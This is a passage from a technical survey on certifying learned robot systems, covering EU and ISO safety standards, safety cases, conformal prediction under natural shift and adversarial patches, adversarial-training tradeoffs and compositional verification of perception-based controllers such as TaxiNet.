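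The ultrasonic sensor needs its own evidence, because the camera may fail every time the robot faces glass, leaving only the ultrasonic sensor. On a wet floor the ultrasonic sensor hardly helps, because both sensors rely on the same brakes. Some researchers write such arguments with probabilities, in a form that a computer can check.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will be binding for most robots sold in Europe from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must assess and reduce risks, and keep a technical file that records the remaining risks and the results of tests and calculations. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how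 the manufacturer developed and validated it. This material could support a safety case, but the required documents do not include an argument that the evidence is sufficient.

Several requirements are aimed at machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. The Regulation sets no permitted failure rate for any of these requirements. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the machine must come as close as possible.

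An outside body must assess any machine-learning system that has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function. If the system is built into a machine, the assessment covers only that system. A learned policy that performs no safety function needs no such assessment, so manufacturers have a reason to put a conventional guard around the policy and have the guard perform the safety function.

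None of the Regulation's 38 definitions explains "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance website, points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also the far more common ones whose training ends before sale. The answer may matter less for devices that detect people, which are on a second list. Manufacturers can certify their own products on that list only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are officially recognised as a way to meet the law. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet covers AI. A camera sold as a person detector would therefore need outside assessment even if its network stops learning before sale.

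The EU's AI Act was also going to apply, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 exempts machinery from most of its requirements for high-risk systems. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules for other products that contain high-risk AI will apply from the same date, so the change does not by itself create a longer wait. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change "so concerning" because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards. Whether protection gets weaker depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

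### ISO 10218 and industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, is much more specific. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition lists the safety functions of a robot installation and gives most of them a default performance level. These levels, defined in ISO 13849-1, limit the rate of dangerous failures. An emergency stop must reach level c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. A protective stop, triggered by a light curtain or similar device, must reach level d, which means fewer than one per million hours. Designers may choose another level if they justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

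The standard also limits the force and pressure of any contact between a collaborative robot and a person. The limits differ for a hand that is trapped and an arm that is pushed aside. They apply to the robot's body, whatever software controls it, so a manufacturer can test whether the robot meets them without knowing how a policy chooses its movements.

A neural network that triggers the protective stop is much harder to certify. Showing level d by trials alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Designers can avoid the problem by having a light curtain or a safety-rated laser scanner trigger the stop and keeping the learned policy outside the safety function. This works as long as people stay out of the robot's reach while it moves, so it is less useful for a robot that has to hand someone a cup.

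ISO 10218 is voluntary in Europe, although The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) expects it to become mandatory. An annex to CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European edition, describes the standard as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the law. Authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave ISO 10218:2025 harmonised status on 7 September 2026, but only under the old directive. The same decision repeals the whole list of standards harmonised under that directive from 20 January 2027.

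The standard therefore needs a new listing under the Regulation. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 standards for this purpose. The Commission planned to attach restrictions where an old standard does not cover a new requirement, such as AI safety. A robot maker could then follow ISO 10218 in full and still have to show separately that its learned components are safe.

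### Legged and humanoid robots

Robots that fall over without power do not yet have their own safety standard. According to the original proposal for one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), this gap exists because the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

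The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will close only part of this gap. ISO describes a draft that covers only workplaces closed to the public and excludes robots that an operator steers remotely. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, is to follow. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a review of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots found none published by September 2026. Jin's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports that one international standard for walking robots appeared around then. It defines tests of how well the robots move on stairs, slopes and obstacles, which measure performance rather than safety.

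The Machinery Regulation also applies to humanoids, and some of its rules fit them badly. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the power to the motors concerned. A humanoid can use an exception that allows the power to stay on if the stopped condition is monitored. A power failure must also not create a hazard, but a humanoid whose battery fails will fall. A manufacturer would probably have to rely on the clause about the state of the art, and no standard defines how close to the requirement a design must come.

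China may be the first to have binding rules for humanoids. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a one-week consultation on whether to write nine planned mandatory national standards, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety.

### Cars and aircraft

The Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles and most aircraft equipment, which have their own approval laws. Two voluntary standards deal with automated driving. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component failing, for instance when low sun degrades a camera's image. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must then reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

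UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and an independent assessment. The case must address a long list of topics, including maintenance, other road users and the quality of training data. The developer chooses the technology and the acceptable level of risk, so a vehicle can conform to UL 4600 without meeting any particular accident rate.

Aviation has the strictest tradition of software assurance, but neural networks do not fit its usual guidance, DO-178C. Engineers following DO-178C trace code back to written requirements, and no requirement corresponds to an individual weight in a neural network. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions, and verifies the trained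 network again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. The paper covers only networks that stop learning before approval.

| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published; harmonised under the old directive only | No |
| ISO 25785-1, self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft in June 2026; unpublished in September | No |
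| ISO 13482, service robots | 2014 edition; ISO had a final draft of the next in June 2026 | No |
| Chinese standards for humanoids | Plans under consultation in December 2026 | Intended to be |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | Published in 2022 | No |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | Third edition published in 2023 | No |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Concept paper from 2024; formal proposal in November 2025 | No |

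The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but The Robot Report notes that large American customers often write it into their contracts and that the workplace safety regulator may use it as a benchmark.

### Accidents in one document, attacks in another

Most of these documents deal with either accidents or attacks. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. ISO 10218 now has cybersecurity requirements, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety" (ANSI, *ISO 10218-1:2025*). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

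Dividing safety from security makes sense for many hazards, since a worn brake and a stolen password call for different experts. It works badly for an adversarial patch. Nobody has broken into the robot, the software is unaltered, and the camera records the patch correctly, so a security team that looks for unauthorised access finds nothing. A safety team that estimates how often a harmful pattern occurs by chance will get a rate close to zero. Aviation's security rules protect aircraft systems against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions", and a pattern painted beside a runway is not obviously electronic. EASA does, however, ask developers to assess attacks specific to AI in its guidance on machine learning.

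The Machinery Regulation is broader than most standards. It requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against accidental and intentional corruption, and control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". On a plain reading, the second requirement could cover an attack with a printed patch, since researchers have published such attacks on real robot arms. But the Regulation contains no threat model, so a manufacturer can't tell from it how large a patch the robot must withstand.

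The standard that is supposed to supply such details, EN 50742, covers protection against corruption, but an adversarial patch corrupts neither software nor stored data. According to INRS, the French workplace safety institute, the standard also has to suit everything from cordless screwdrivers to vehicle lifts, which leaves little room to address the weaknesses of robot vision. The European Commission's minutes give October 2026 as the target publication date and describe supplementary certificates for machines approved under the old directive, which can cover cyber-safety, AI safety or both. One assessor could therefore check the network's accuracy and another its protection against tampering, without either testing the network against a patch.

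### Can a safety case be more than paperwork?

Critics object that people who write a safety case know the conclusion before they start and will look for evidence that supports it. The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a box-ticking exercise. About 40 percent of the identified hazards were still open when the contractor presented the work as finished.

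Developers of learned robots can easily make the same mistake. They grow confident when a fleet has had no accidents so far, and they usually choose the test scenarios and pay the assessor. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form that the people who operate the aircraft could understand and use.

Supporters reply that an explicit claim can be shown to be false before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600 builds on this and calls for developers to attach measurements to claims and track them after deployment. Suppose the developer of the stopping robot has weakened the first sub-claim to match the evidence, so it now allows an excessive distance error in at most 1 percent of approaches. If the log shows 25 such errors in the first 1,000 approaches, even the weaker sub-claim is almost certainly false, because a robot that met the limit would make 25 or more errors in fewer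 than one in 10,000 runs of that length. All 25 approaches may have ended in a safe stop, in which case a record of collisions alone would not have revealed the problem.

This reply works for errors that occur often enough to count, but not for untried attacks or hazards that the case never mentions. The law also gives outsiders little help. The European Union's Regulation limits the use of recorded safety data to showing compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. Its definition of a "substantial modification" includes only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it excludes a planned retraining of the robot's perception network, even though the 459 approaches were evidence about the old network.

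## Can one guarantee cover both natural error and deliberate attack?

Standards bodies put accidents and attacks in separate documents, and researchers disagree about whether they also need separate mathematics. Those who prove worst-case bounds argue that a limit on error covers both noise and attack, because the proof doesn't depend on what caused the error. Those who prefer statistical bounds think such limits are too rigid for a robot whose surroundings change.

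One guarantee for the controller can cover both natural error and deliberate attack. If the wall robot's distance estimate is never more than 0.3 m too long, the robot stops in time whether glare, a worn lens or a printed patch caused the error. The dispute is about how anyone could establish the 0.3 m bound, because that depends on the images.

### Natural changes are large in pixel terms

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the road has the value 0.2. A thin fog that mixes 30 percent of a light grey (0.9) into every pixel raises the road to 0.41, although a driver would hardly slow down for it. This change of 0.21 is nearly seven times the bound of 8/255 that researchers often use for attacks, so a proof for that bound does not cover the fog.

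Widening the bound to 0.21 would include the fog, but it would also let an attacker darken the marking to 0.4 and lighten the road to 0.4. The marking would then be invisible, so no network could locate it. Engineers can instead describe fog by its density alone and prove the network correct for every density up to 30 percent. This set of foggy images is small enough to be useful, but it doesn't include attacks.

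GUARDIAN, the run-time filter described earlier, adds a measured bound on natural error to a proved bound on the effect of small pixel changes.

### An attacker chooses the case

Statistical bounds cover fog if the calibration data include enough of it, but they fail for a different reason. Engineers could use conformal prediction on 99 clean runs to set the wall robot's 0.3 m limit, so that a new clean run has a 95 percent chance of staying within it.

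The error exceeds the 0.3 m limit in about one clean run in twenty. Suppose these are the runs in which low sun shines through the loading door. Someone who opens the door only when the sun is low can make every run exceed the limit. Coverage then falls from 95 percent to zero, even though the calibration data already includes such images. The new run is no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the 95 percent guarantee does not apply to it. More clean runs would not help, since they would only measure the clean error more precisely.

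### What the repairs must know in advance

When engineers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration data. Suppose it rained in 20 percent of the calibration runs and will rain in 60 percent of future ones. Each rainy run then counts three times as much and each dry run half as much, and the engineers read the 95 percent limit off the weighted errors. This works only if they know both percentages and rain affects the camera as it did before. Reweighting fails for patches, because an image that never occurs in clean data has no finite weight.

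Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for two changes at once. The error in every case may grow by up to ε, and a share ρ of cases may change completely. To cover a share 1 − δ of new cases, the limit must be

Q(1 − δ + ρ) + ε

where Q(p) is the error that a share p of the original cases stay within. For example, suppose 97 percent of the wall robot's clean runs stay within 0.34 m. If 2 percent of runs may change completely and the others may gain 0.05 m of error, a limit of 0.39 m covers 95 percent of runs.

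This formula comes closest to a single guarantee, since it holds whatever causes the changes, but someone has to supply ε and ρ. In this example, no finite limit is certain to be enough unless ρ stays below 5 percent, but an attacker who leaves a patch in view on every run can change all cases. Converting a limit in pixels into a limit in metres also requires a bound on how quickly the network's output can change with its input.

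A third repair, from *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), assumes an attack budget ε, the most an attacker can change each input. For every calibration case, a network verifier bounds the largest error that any such change could cause. The engineers then rank these bounds instead of the ordinary errors. An attacker can make the new case's actual error unusual, but cannot push it above that case's own bound, which is still exchangeable with the calibration bounds.

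They tested this on networks that predict how much reward simulated agents will collect over five steps, with a target coverage of 90 percent. In one task, an attack with a budget of 0.04 reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 74.5 percent. The repaired version covered 96.6 percent, with intervals about 64 percent wider. The attack was simple, so a better one might reduce the ordinary method's coverage further.

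The method works only for networks that a verifier can handle. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) uses randomized smoothing instead of a verifier. In tests by Jeary and colleagues, however, the basic version of its method was so conservative that it returned every possible label for every image.

Methods designed for attacks can also cover some natural changes. When a robot changes its policy, people nearby move differently, so prediction errors recorded under the old policy no longer represent those under the new one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) treats each policy update as a bounded perturbation and enlarges the robot's safety radius by a bound on the update's effect. This works because engineers can limit how much the policy changes, which they cannot do for the weather or an attacker.

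*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) measures the change while the robot is working. A simulated vehicle shares a two-lane corridor with two others and estimates how fast they drift sideways. A generative model then produces artificial calibration errors for that drift speed, and the planner adds a margin for the model's inaccuracy. Across ten environments, the planner met its target of 90 percent coverage. A planner calibrated on one fixed set of data often violated the safety distance when it planned the whole route in advance. Replanning at every step prevented many of these violations, even where coverage was poor.

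The guarantee depends on choosing the right quantity to measure and on having data from similar conditions. An attacker could drive normally while the vehicle takes its measurement, then swerve. Computing each step took about 0.04 s without generating the artificial data and under 0.5 s with it, but the simulated control step was only 0.125 s.

Adaptive conformal methods need less advance knowledge because they adjust the limit as errors come in. Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. Better coverage later does not help a robot that crashes on its first attacked run.

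### Testing whether a new environment fits the proof

Peper and colleagues propose proving that a system is safe in one environment, then calculating the probability that the proof's assumptions hold in a new one.

The first step is to build a model of perception from data. The engineers divide the possible states into cells, place the robot in each cell many times and count how often each estimate occurs. If the estimate is correct in 90 of 100 images, for example, the true probability lies between about 82 and 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The model stores this interval instead of 90 percent. Since the controller and the physics are known, each estimate leads to a known set of possible next cells. The result is an interval Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one and the engineers know each probability only to within an interval.

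In the second step, a program called a probabilistic model checker finds the lowest success probability that the model allows. It uses the most harmful probabilities inside the intervals and, where several next cells are possible, the most harmful cell. If a task needed a correct estimate at each of two steps, the minimum in the example would be 0.82², or 67 percent. The bound is therefore a worst case over intervals estimated statistically from data.

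The third step uses runs from the new environment. For each cell, the engineers treat every possible set of estimate probabilities as equally plausible, then update this belief with the new counts. They draw many sets of probabilities from the updated belief, and the share that lies inside the old intervals is the confidence that the cell still fits. If the whole new environment fits with confidence 1 − γ, the robot succeeds there with probability at least 1 − β, the minimum from the second step.

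The engineers can widen the intervals to make a new environment more likely to fit, but this also adds harmful cases that the model checker must include, which lowers the guaranteed success rate.

On the simulated waypoint task, the median confidence across cells was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment. It was zero for all ten shifted environments, in which the position estimates had a constant offset of at least 2.45 units. The median separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers left out smaller offsets, for which an engineer would most need the answer, because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model.

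The median is also weaker than the theorem requires, because almost half the cells could fit badly without lowering it. Even high confidence in every cell might not be enough. If each of the waypoint task's 576 cells fitted with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fitted would be only 0.3 percent. Similarly, in the first step, the published algorithm allows for the number of possible estimates within a cell but not for the number of cells, so it does not ensure that all the intervals are right at once.

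The second test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A vision network estimated the car's position from images with added noise, while the controller received the exact speed. The researchers divided the states into 1,008 cells and collected 100 images in each. They proved that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991 from two starting states, one at position 0.2 with speed 0.07 and the other at position 0.3 with speed 0.06.

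These starts are very easy. The goal is at position 0.45, and the car is already moving towards it at or near its top speed of 0.07 per step. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, it arrives within four steps even if the controller pushes the wrong way every time. The result shows that the calculation works with a real vision network, but it doesn't show that the network's estimates are good enough to keep the car on course. The researchers checked the fit only on new data with the same noise level, so they did not test Mountain Car in a shifted environment.

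The experiments did not include an attack on either task. The proof would cover an attacker who could only change how often each estimate occurs, and only within the intervals. But a patch may cause an estimate that never occurred in the samples, and the algorithm calculates no interval for such an estimate. Data collected before the attack would not reveal the problem.

### The cost of training against attacks

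Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that training against attacks made natural errors worse on a wheeled robot that follows a person. This weakens the case for replacing two separate defences with one robust network. One of the robot's networks reads hand gestures that switch the following mode on and off, and another turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements.

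They trained four versions of the laser network. Three came with a proof that the network never outputs a command to drive forward when certain readings show an obstacle closer than 20 cm. Each version then attempted seven scenarios, such as driving around a table or through a narrow hallway.

| Readings that must prevent forward movement | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
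| None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring rays under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One ray under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One ray under 20 cm, others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network did best, but the researchers found altered readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other three were provably immune to this. The table therefore shows that the narrow safety guarantee came with lower reliability. With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven and five could easily be chance, but that between seven and zero could not.

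The gesture network misread two gestures across its seven scenarios, both after ordinary training and after training against changes of one brightness level out of 255. Training against changes of two levels, which people can't see, raised the number to 18. The increase may have been larger than necessary because the researchers retrained only the last few layers of the network.

A follow-up by Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models with newer training methods. In its test of natural shift, driving networks learned from summer and winter images, then drove in a simulator in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. Most of the networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Ordinary training also gave the best results across the four conditions,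 while none of the networks trained to resist attacks that make small pixel changes could handle autumn or night.

The gesture results were more encouraging. The largest network, trained with the most advanced method, correctly classified 88.9 percent of new images and 89.7 percent of attacked validation images. With ordinary training, the same network scored 85.9 and 20.8 percent. The advanced method therefore did not measurably reduce this network's accuracy on new images, although a smaller network with ordinary training reached 94.1 percent on them. The researchers still concluded that the loss of accuracy generally outweighs the gain in robustness.

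Guo and colleagues later found a much smaller drop in undisturbed success when they trained the policy π0 to resist disturbance. During training, they searched for the most harmful small errors in its actions and concentrated on the kinds of input disturbance that lowered its success most. Its success rate without disturbance fell from 96.0 to 95.5 percent, while its average under 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6 to 76.6 percent. Training on randomly chosen input disturbances left that average at 61.8 percent, so searching for the worst case helped against natural errors. When a real arm was trained on 25 demonstrations to pick up a bowl, its success rate under disturbance was 92.5 percent with this method and 37.5 percent without it.

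The 2021 result therefore does not hold in general, because the drawback depends on the size of the network and how it is trained. But the protection seems to extend mainly to changes that resemble the training disturbances. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8 to 93.8 percent, while success under external force, which was not part of the training, rose only from 37.1 to 40.8 percent. These gains are also experimental averages, and none of them is certified.

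### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tested one certificate against both a natural shift and an attacker who knew how the certificate worked. The taxiing aircraft would suit such a test, because its networks are small enough to verify and a flight simulator can change the weather and time of day.

The engineers would publish the safety property, the certificate and its assumptions before the tests began. One group would then run the aircraft in fog, at dusk and on an unfamiliar runway. They would need 59 runs without a failure in one of these conditions to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate there is below 5 percent. A second group, with full access to the network and the certificate, would look for the most harmful patch or pixel change the threat model allows. This group should also attack in fog, since the errors caused by the fog and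 the attack may add up.

The engineers would have to interpret the two groups' results differently. A single successful attack within the stated limits would disprove a worst-case certificate, but a failed search would give little evidence about attacks that nobody tried. The engineers would also have to compare the aircraft's performance with that of two others, one certified only for natural errors and one only for attacks. If the combined certificate held and the aircraft taxied about as well as the slower of the other two, a single guarantee would be practical. If it held only because the aircraft hardly moved, separate guarantees would be better.

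## Do guarantees for parts add up to a guarantee for the robot?

Engineers keep changing a robot after they have certified it. They retrain the vision network for a new warehouse, replace a gearbox or tune the planner, and their safety evidence then describes an earlier version of the robot. If they could certify each part separately, they could renew only the evidence for the part they changed and avoid much of the work of recertifying the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that after updating a learned component, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again if the new component provides the same guarantees to the other parts.

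The difficulty is that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe together.

### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes of its inputs and what it then promises of its outputs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who developed it to check systems one component at a time. The robot that drives towards a wall at 2 m/s could have three contracts:

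| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The hall lights are on | Distance estimate within 0.3 m |
| Controller | Distance estimate within 0.3 m | Full braking command while the wall is at least 1.2 m away |
| Brakes | Full braking command at no more than 2 m/s | Robot stops within 1.2 m |

Each guarantee supplies the next assumption, so together the contracts show that the robot stops before the wall whenever the lights are on.

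Contracts also determine which replacements are acceptable. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the formal condition. Let A₁ be the set of behaviours that the old contract assumes and G₁ the set that it guarantees. A new contract (A₂, G₂) can take its place if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

A replacement component must work in every condition where the old one did, with a guarantee at least as strong. A network guaranteed accurate to 0.2 m in the same lighting qualifies, but one whose 0.1 m accuracy is guaranteed only in daylight does not, even if its average error is smaller.

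Both sides of a contract must also interpret it the same way. Zheng and colleagues want each interface to specify units, coordinate systems and how long a reading is valid. For example, if the camera sits 0.3 m behind the front bumper, a wall ahead is 0.3 m farther from the lens than from the bumper. If the vision team reports the distance from the lens and the braking team takes it as the distance from the bumper, each could meet the contract as it reads it, and the robot could still hit the wall.

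### The circle that feedback creates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the simplest rule for combining two parts:

If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Here M₁ is the controller and the vehicle, M₂ is the camera and the perception network, and P is the safety property. The first statement means that M₁ satisfies P in any system where the assumption A holds. The word "true" in the second means that M₂ must satisfy A without any assumptions.

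That condition is hard to meet in a closed loop, because perception and control depend on each other. Suppose engineers prove that the estimate is right whenever the robot is in the corridor, and that the robot stays in the corridor whenever the estimate is right. Both statements can be true even if the robot is outside the corridor with a wrong estimate, because each proof assumes the other's conclusion and neither assumption is proved independently.

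Perception contracts break this circle by reasoning forward in time. If the robot starts in the corridor, an accurate estimate keeps it there, where the next estimate will also be accurate. But the argument requires both conditions to hold at every step, and the evidence about a learned component usually allows some exceptions.

### Separate margins can fail together

Engineers often test how much error a part can tolerate while every other part works normally. The wall robot starts braking at an estimated 1.5 m. It passes a test of its distance estimate and a test of weaker brakes, but it fails when both problems occur at once:

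| Fault | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.3 m too long | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 m | Stops in time |
| Braking at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 | 0.2 + 1.25 = 1.45 m | Stops in time |
| Both | 1.45 + 0.3 = 1.75 m | Hits the wall at 0.9 m/s |

Both tests used the same spare distance. To avoid this, the engineers have to divide that distance between the parts. If e is the distance error in metres and a is the deceleration in m/s², the robot is safe when

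0.2 + 2/a + e ≤ 1.5

They could, for instance, allow an error of 0.15 m and a deceleration of 1.75 m/s². Both contracts then hold at the same time, but each part has a smaller margin than it appeared to have when tested separately.

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves that a general version of this problem arises for software agents. In its example, an AI agent reads a risk score of 0.46 from a record labelled as a credit check and proposes to approve a payment. The policy allows approval up to a score of 0.60 for a credit check, but only up to 0.52 for a sanctions screening. The true score may be up to 0.10 higher than the recorded one, and the record may really be a sanctions screening. If only the score is wrong, the true score is at most 0.56, which is acceptable for a credit check. If only the label is wrong, the score of 0.46 is acceptable for a sanctions screening. If both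 are wrong, the true score may be as high as 0.56, which is over the 0.52 limit for a sanctions screening.

Their theorem states that for some safety rules, but not necessarily all, both separate checks pass and the joint check fails. They also calculated that, in a simple case where a wrong label lowers the limit by Δ and the score can rise by ε, the unsafe scores that pass both checks span an interval of length min(Δ, ε), here 0.08.

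The theorem is about data records, but the same arithmetic applies to the wall robot. The distance error adds 0.3 m to the distance needed and the weak brakes add 0.25 m, so the gap is 0.25 m wide. Any braking point from 1.5 m up to 1.75 m passes both separate tests but fails the joint one.

Delattre and colleagues close the gap by checking the full range of scores for every possible label. Robot engineers could similarly list the possible faults and check the full range of perception errors for each. But the list has to include combinations of faults, and ten parts that can each be sound or worn have 1,024 combinations.

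### Small failure rates add up

Suppose a perception module meets its error limit in 99.9 percent of camera frames, and the robot drives for a minute at ten frames per second. The union bound adds the failure rates of all 600 frames, so it shows only that the chance of at least one failure is at most 60 percent. If failures were independent across frames, the chance would be 45 percent. If all the failures fell in the same few runs, the chance could be as low as 0.1 percent.

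The union bound is pessimistic, but it holds however the failures depend on one another, which engineers seldom know for a learned component. To prove with this bound that the failure rate is at most 1 percent per minute, they would have to show that the module fails in at most one frame in 60,000.

The bound also adds failure probabilities across components. If each of 20 parts meets its contract in 99 percent of runs, the bound guarantees only that all of them do so in at least 80 percent of runs. Calibrating the perception error on whole runs avoids adding failure probabilities across frames, but the result then depends on how the rest of the robot moved during those runs.

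### A new part changes what the others meet

A lane-keeping network might misjudge the car's position in 0.1 percent of frames near the lane centre and in 10 percent near the edge. With the old planner, the car spends 1 percent of its time near the edge, so the network's overall error rate is 0.2 percent. A new planner takes corners more tightly, and the car spends 20 percent of its time near the edge. The overall error rate rises to 2.1 percent, although the network is unchanged.

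The network's contract would still hold after the change if it limited the error rate at each position separately, since those rates stayed the same, but not if it limited only the average. This is a serious problem for learned components because testers usually measure average error rates, which depend on where the other components took the robot.

### Deriving what perception has to get right

Păsăreanu and colleagues first calculated which perception errors a taxiing aircraft can tolerate, analyzing only the parts of the system outside the perception network. The network is Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet, which is much larger than the version that reads 8-by-16-pixel images.

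Their method has four steps:

1. Describe the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states. In the simplest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the middle or on the right of the taxiway, and points left, straight ahead or right.
2. Let the perception network output any estimate at any time, however wrong.
3. Find the failures, which are leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees, and work backwards to the estimates that make them unavoidable.
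4. Remove those estimates. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption, which means that the modelled aircraft is safe if perception stays within them and can fail if it does not.

The result can be much more lenient than requiring accurate estimates. If an aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and points right, it has to turn left at once. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so all three are acceptable, although only one is correct. If the aircraft is on the right but points straight ahead, six of the nine are acceptable.

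This assumption doesn't depend on a particular network, so it stays valid when engineers retrain TaxiNet. But the combination rule also requires a proof that the camera and the network satisfy it, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. They suggest using the assumption to train and test networks, or to monitor the network's output during operation.

A monitor can't see the aircraft's true position, so it needs a second, stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. For the simplest model, this assumption has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. In effect, the monitor calculates where the aircraft must be from its known starting point and the commands it has received. This works in the model because each command has exactly one result. If a gust of wind moved a real aircraft sideways, the calculated position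 would be wrong.

The method handles finer models too. With 101 positions across the taxiway, the assumption has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

A model checker confirmed that the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway in the model. The researchers then estimated TaxiNet's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated how often the monitor would have to intervene. As the journey gets longer, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft before it finishes taxiing approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

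### Passing safe states from one stretch to the next

A sequel, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), calculates failure probabilities instead. It divides a journey into scenarios, such as 20 time steps in bright light or 20 in the dark, and measures the network's errors separately for each. TaxiNet classified the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones.

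The table shows the highest probability of failure over two scenarios for an aircraft that has at least a 90 percent chance of starting in the middle and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Average of all images, twice | 30.7% |

An analysis based on the average gives 30.7 percent, which is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxies in bright light and far too low for one that taxies in the dark.

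Watson and colleagues combine scenarios with statements of the form {φ} C {ψ} {ε}. Such a statement means that if the probabilities of the starting states satisfy condition φ, scenario C fails with probability at most ε, and otherwise ends with probabilities that satisfy ψ. A second scenario with starting condition φ′ and failure limit ε′ can follow if ψ implies φ′. The pair then fails with probability at most

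1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)

The rule can multiply the two probabilities without assuming independence, because the bound ε′ holds for every starting distribution that satisfies φ′. If a scenario ends with the same condition it started with, engineers can repeat it k times, and the bound on the probability of failure becomes 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

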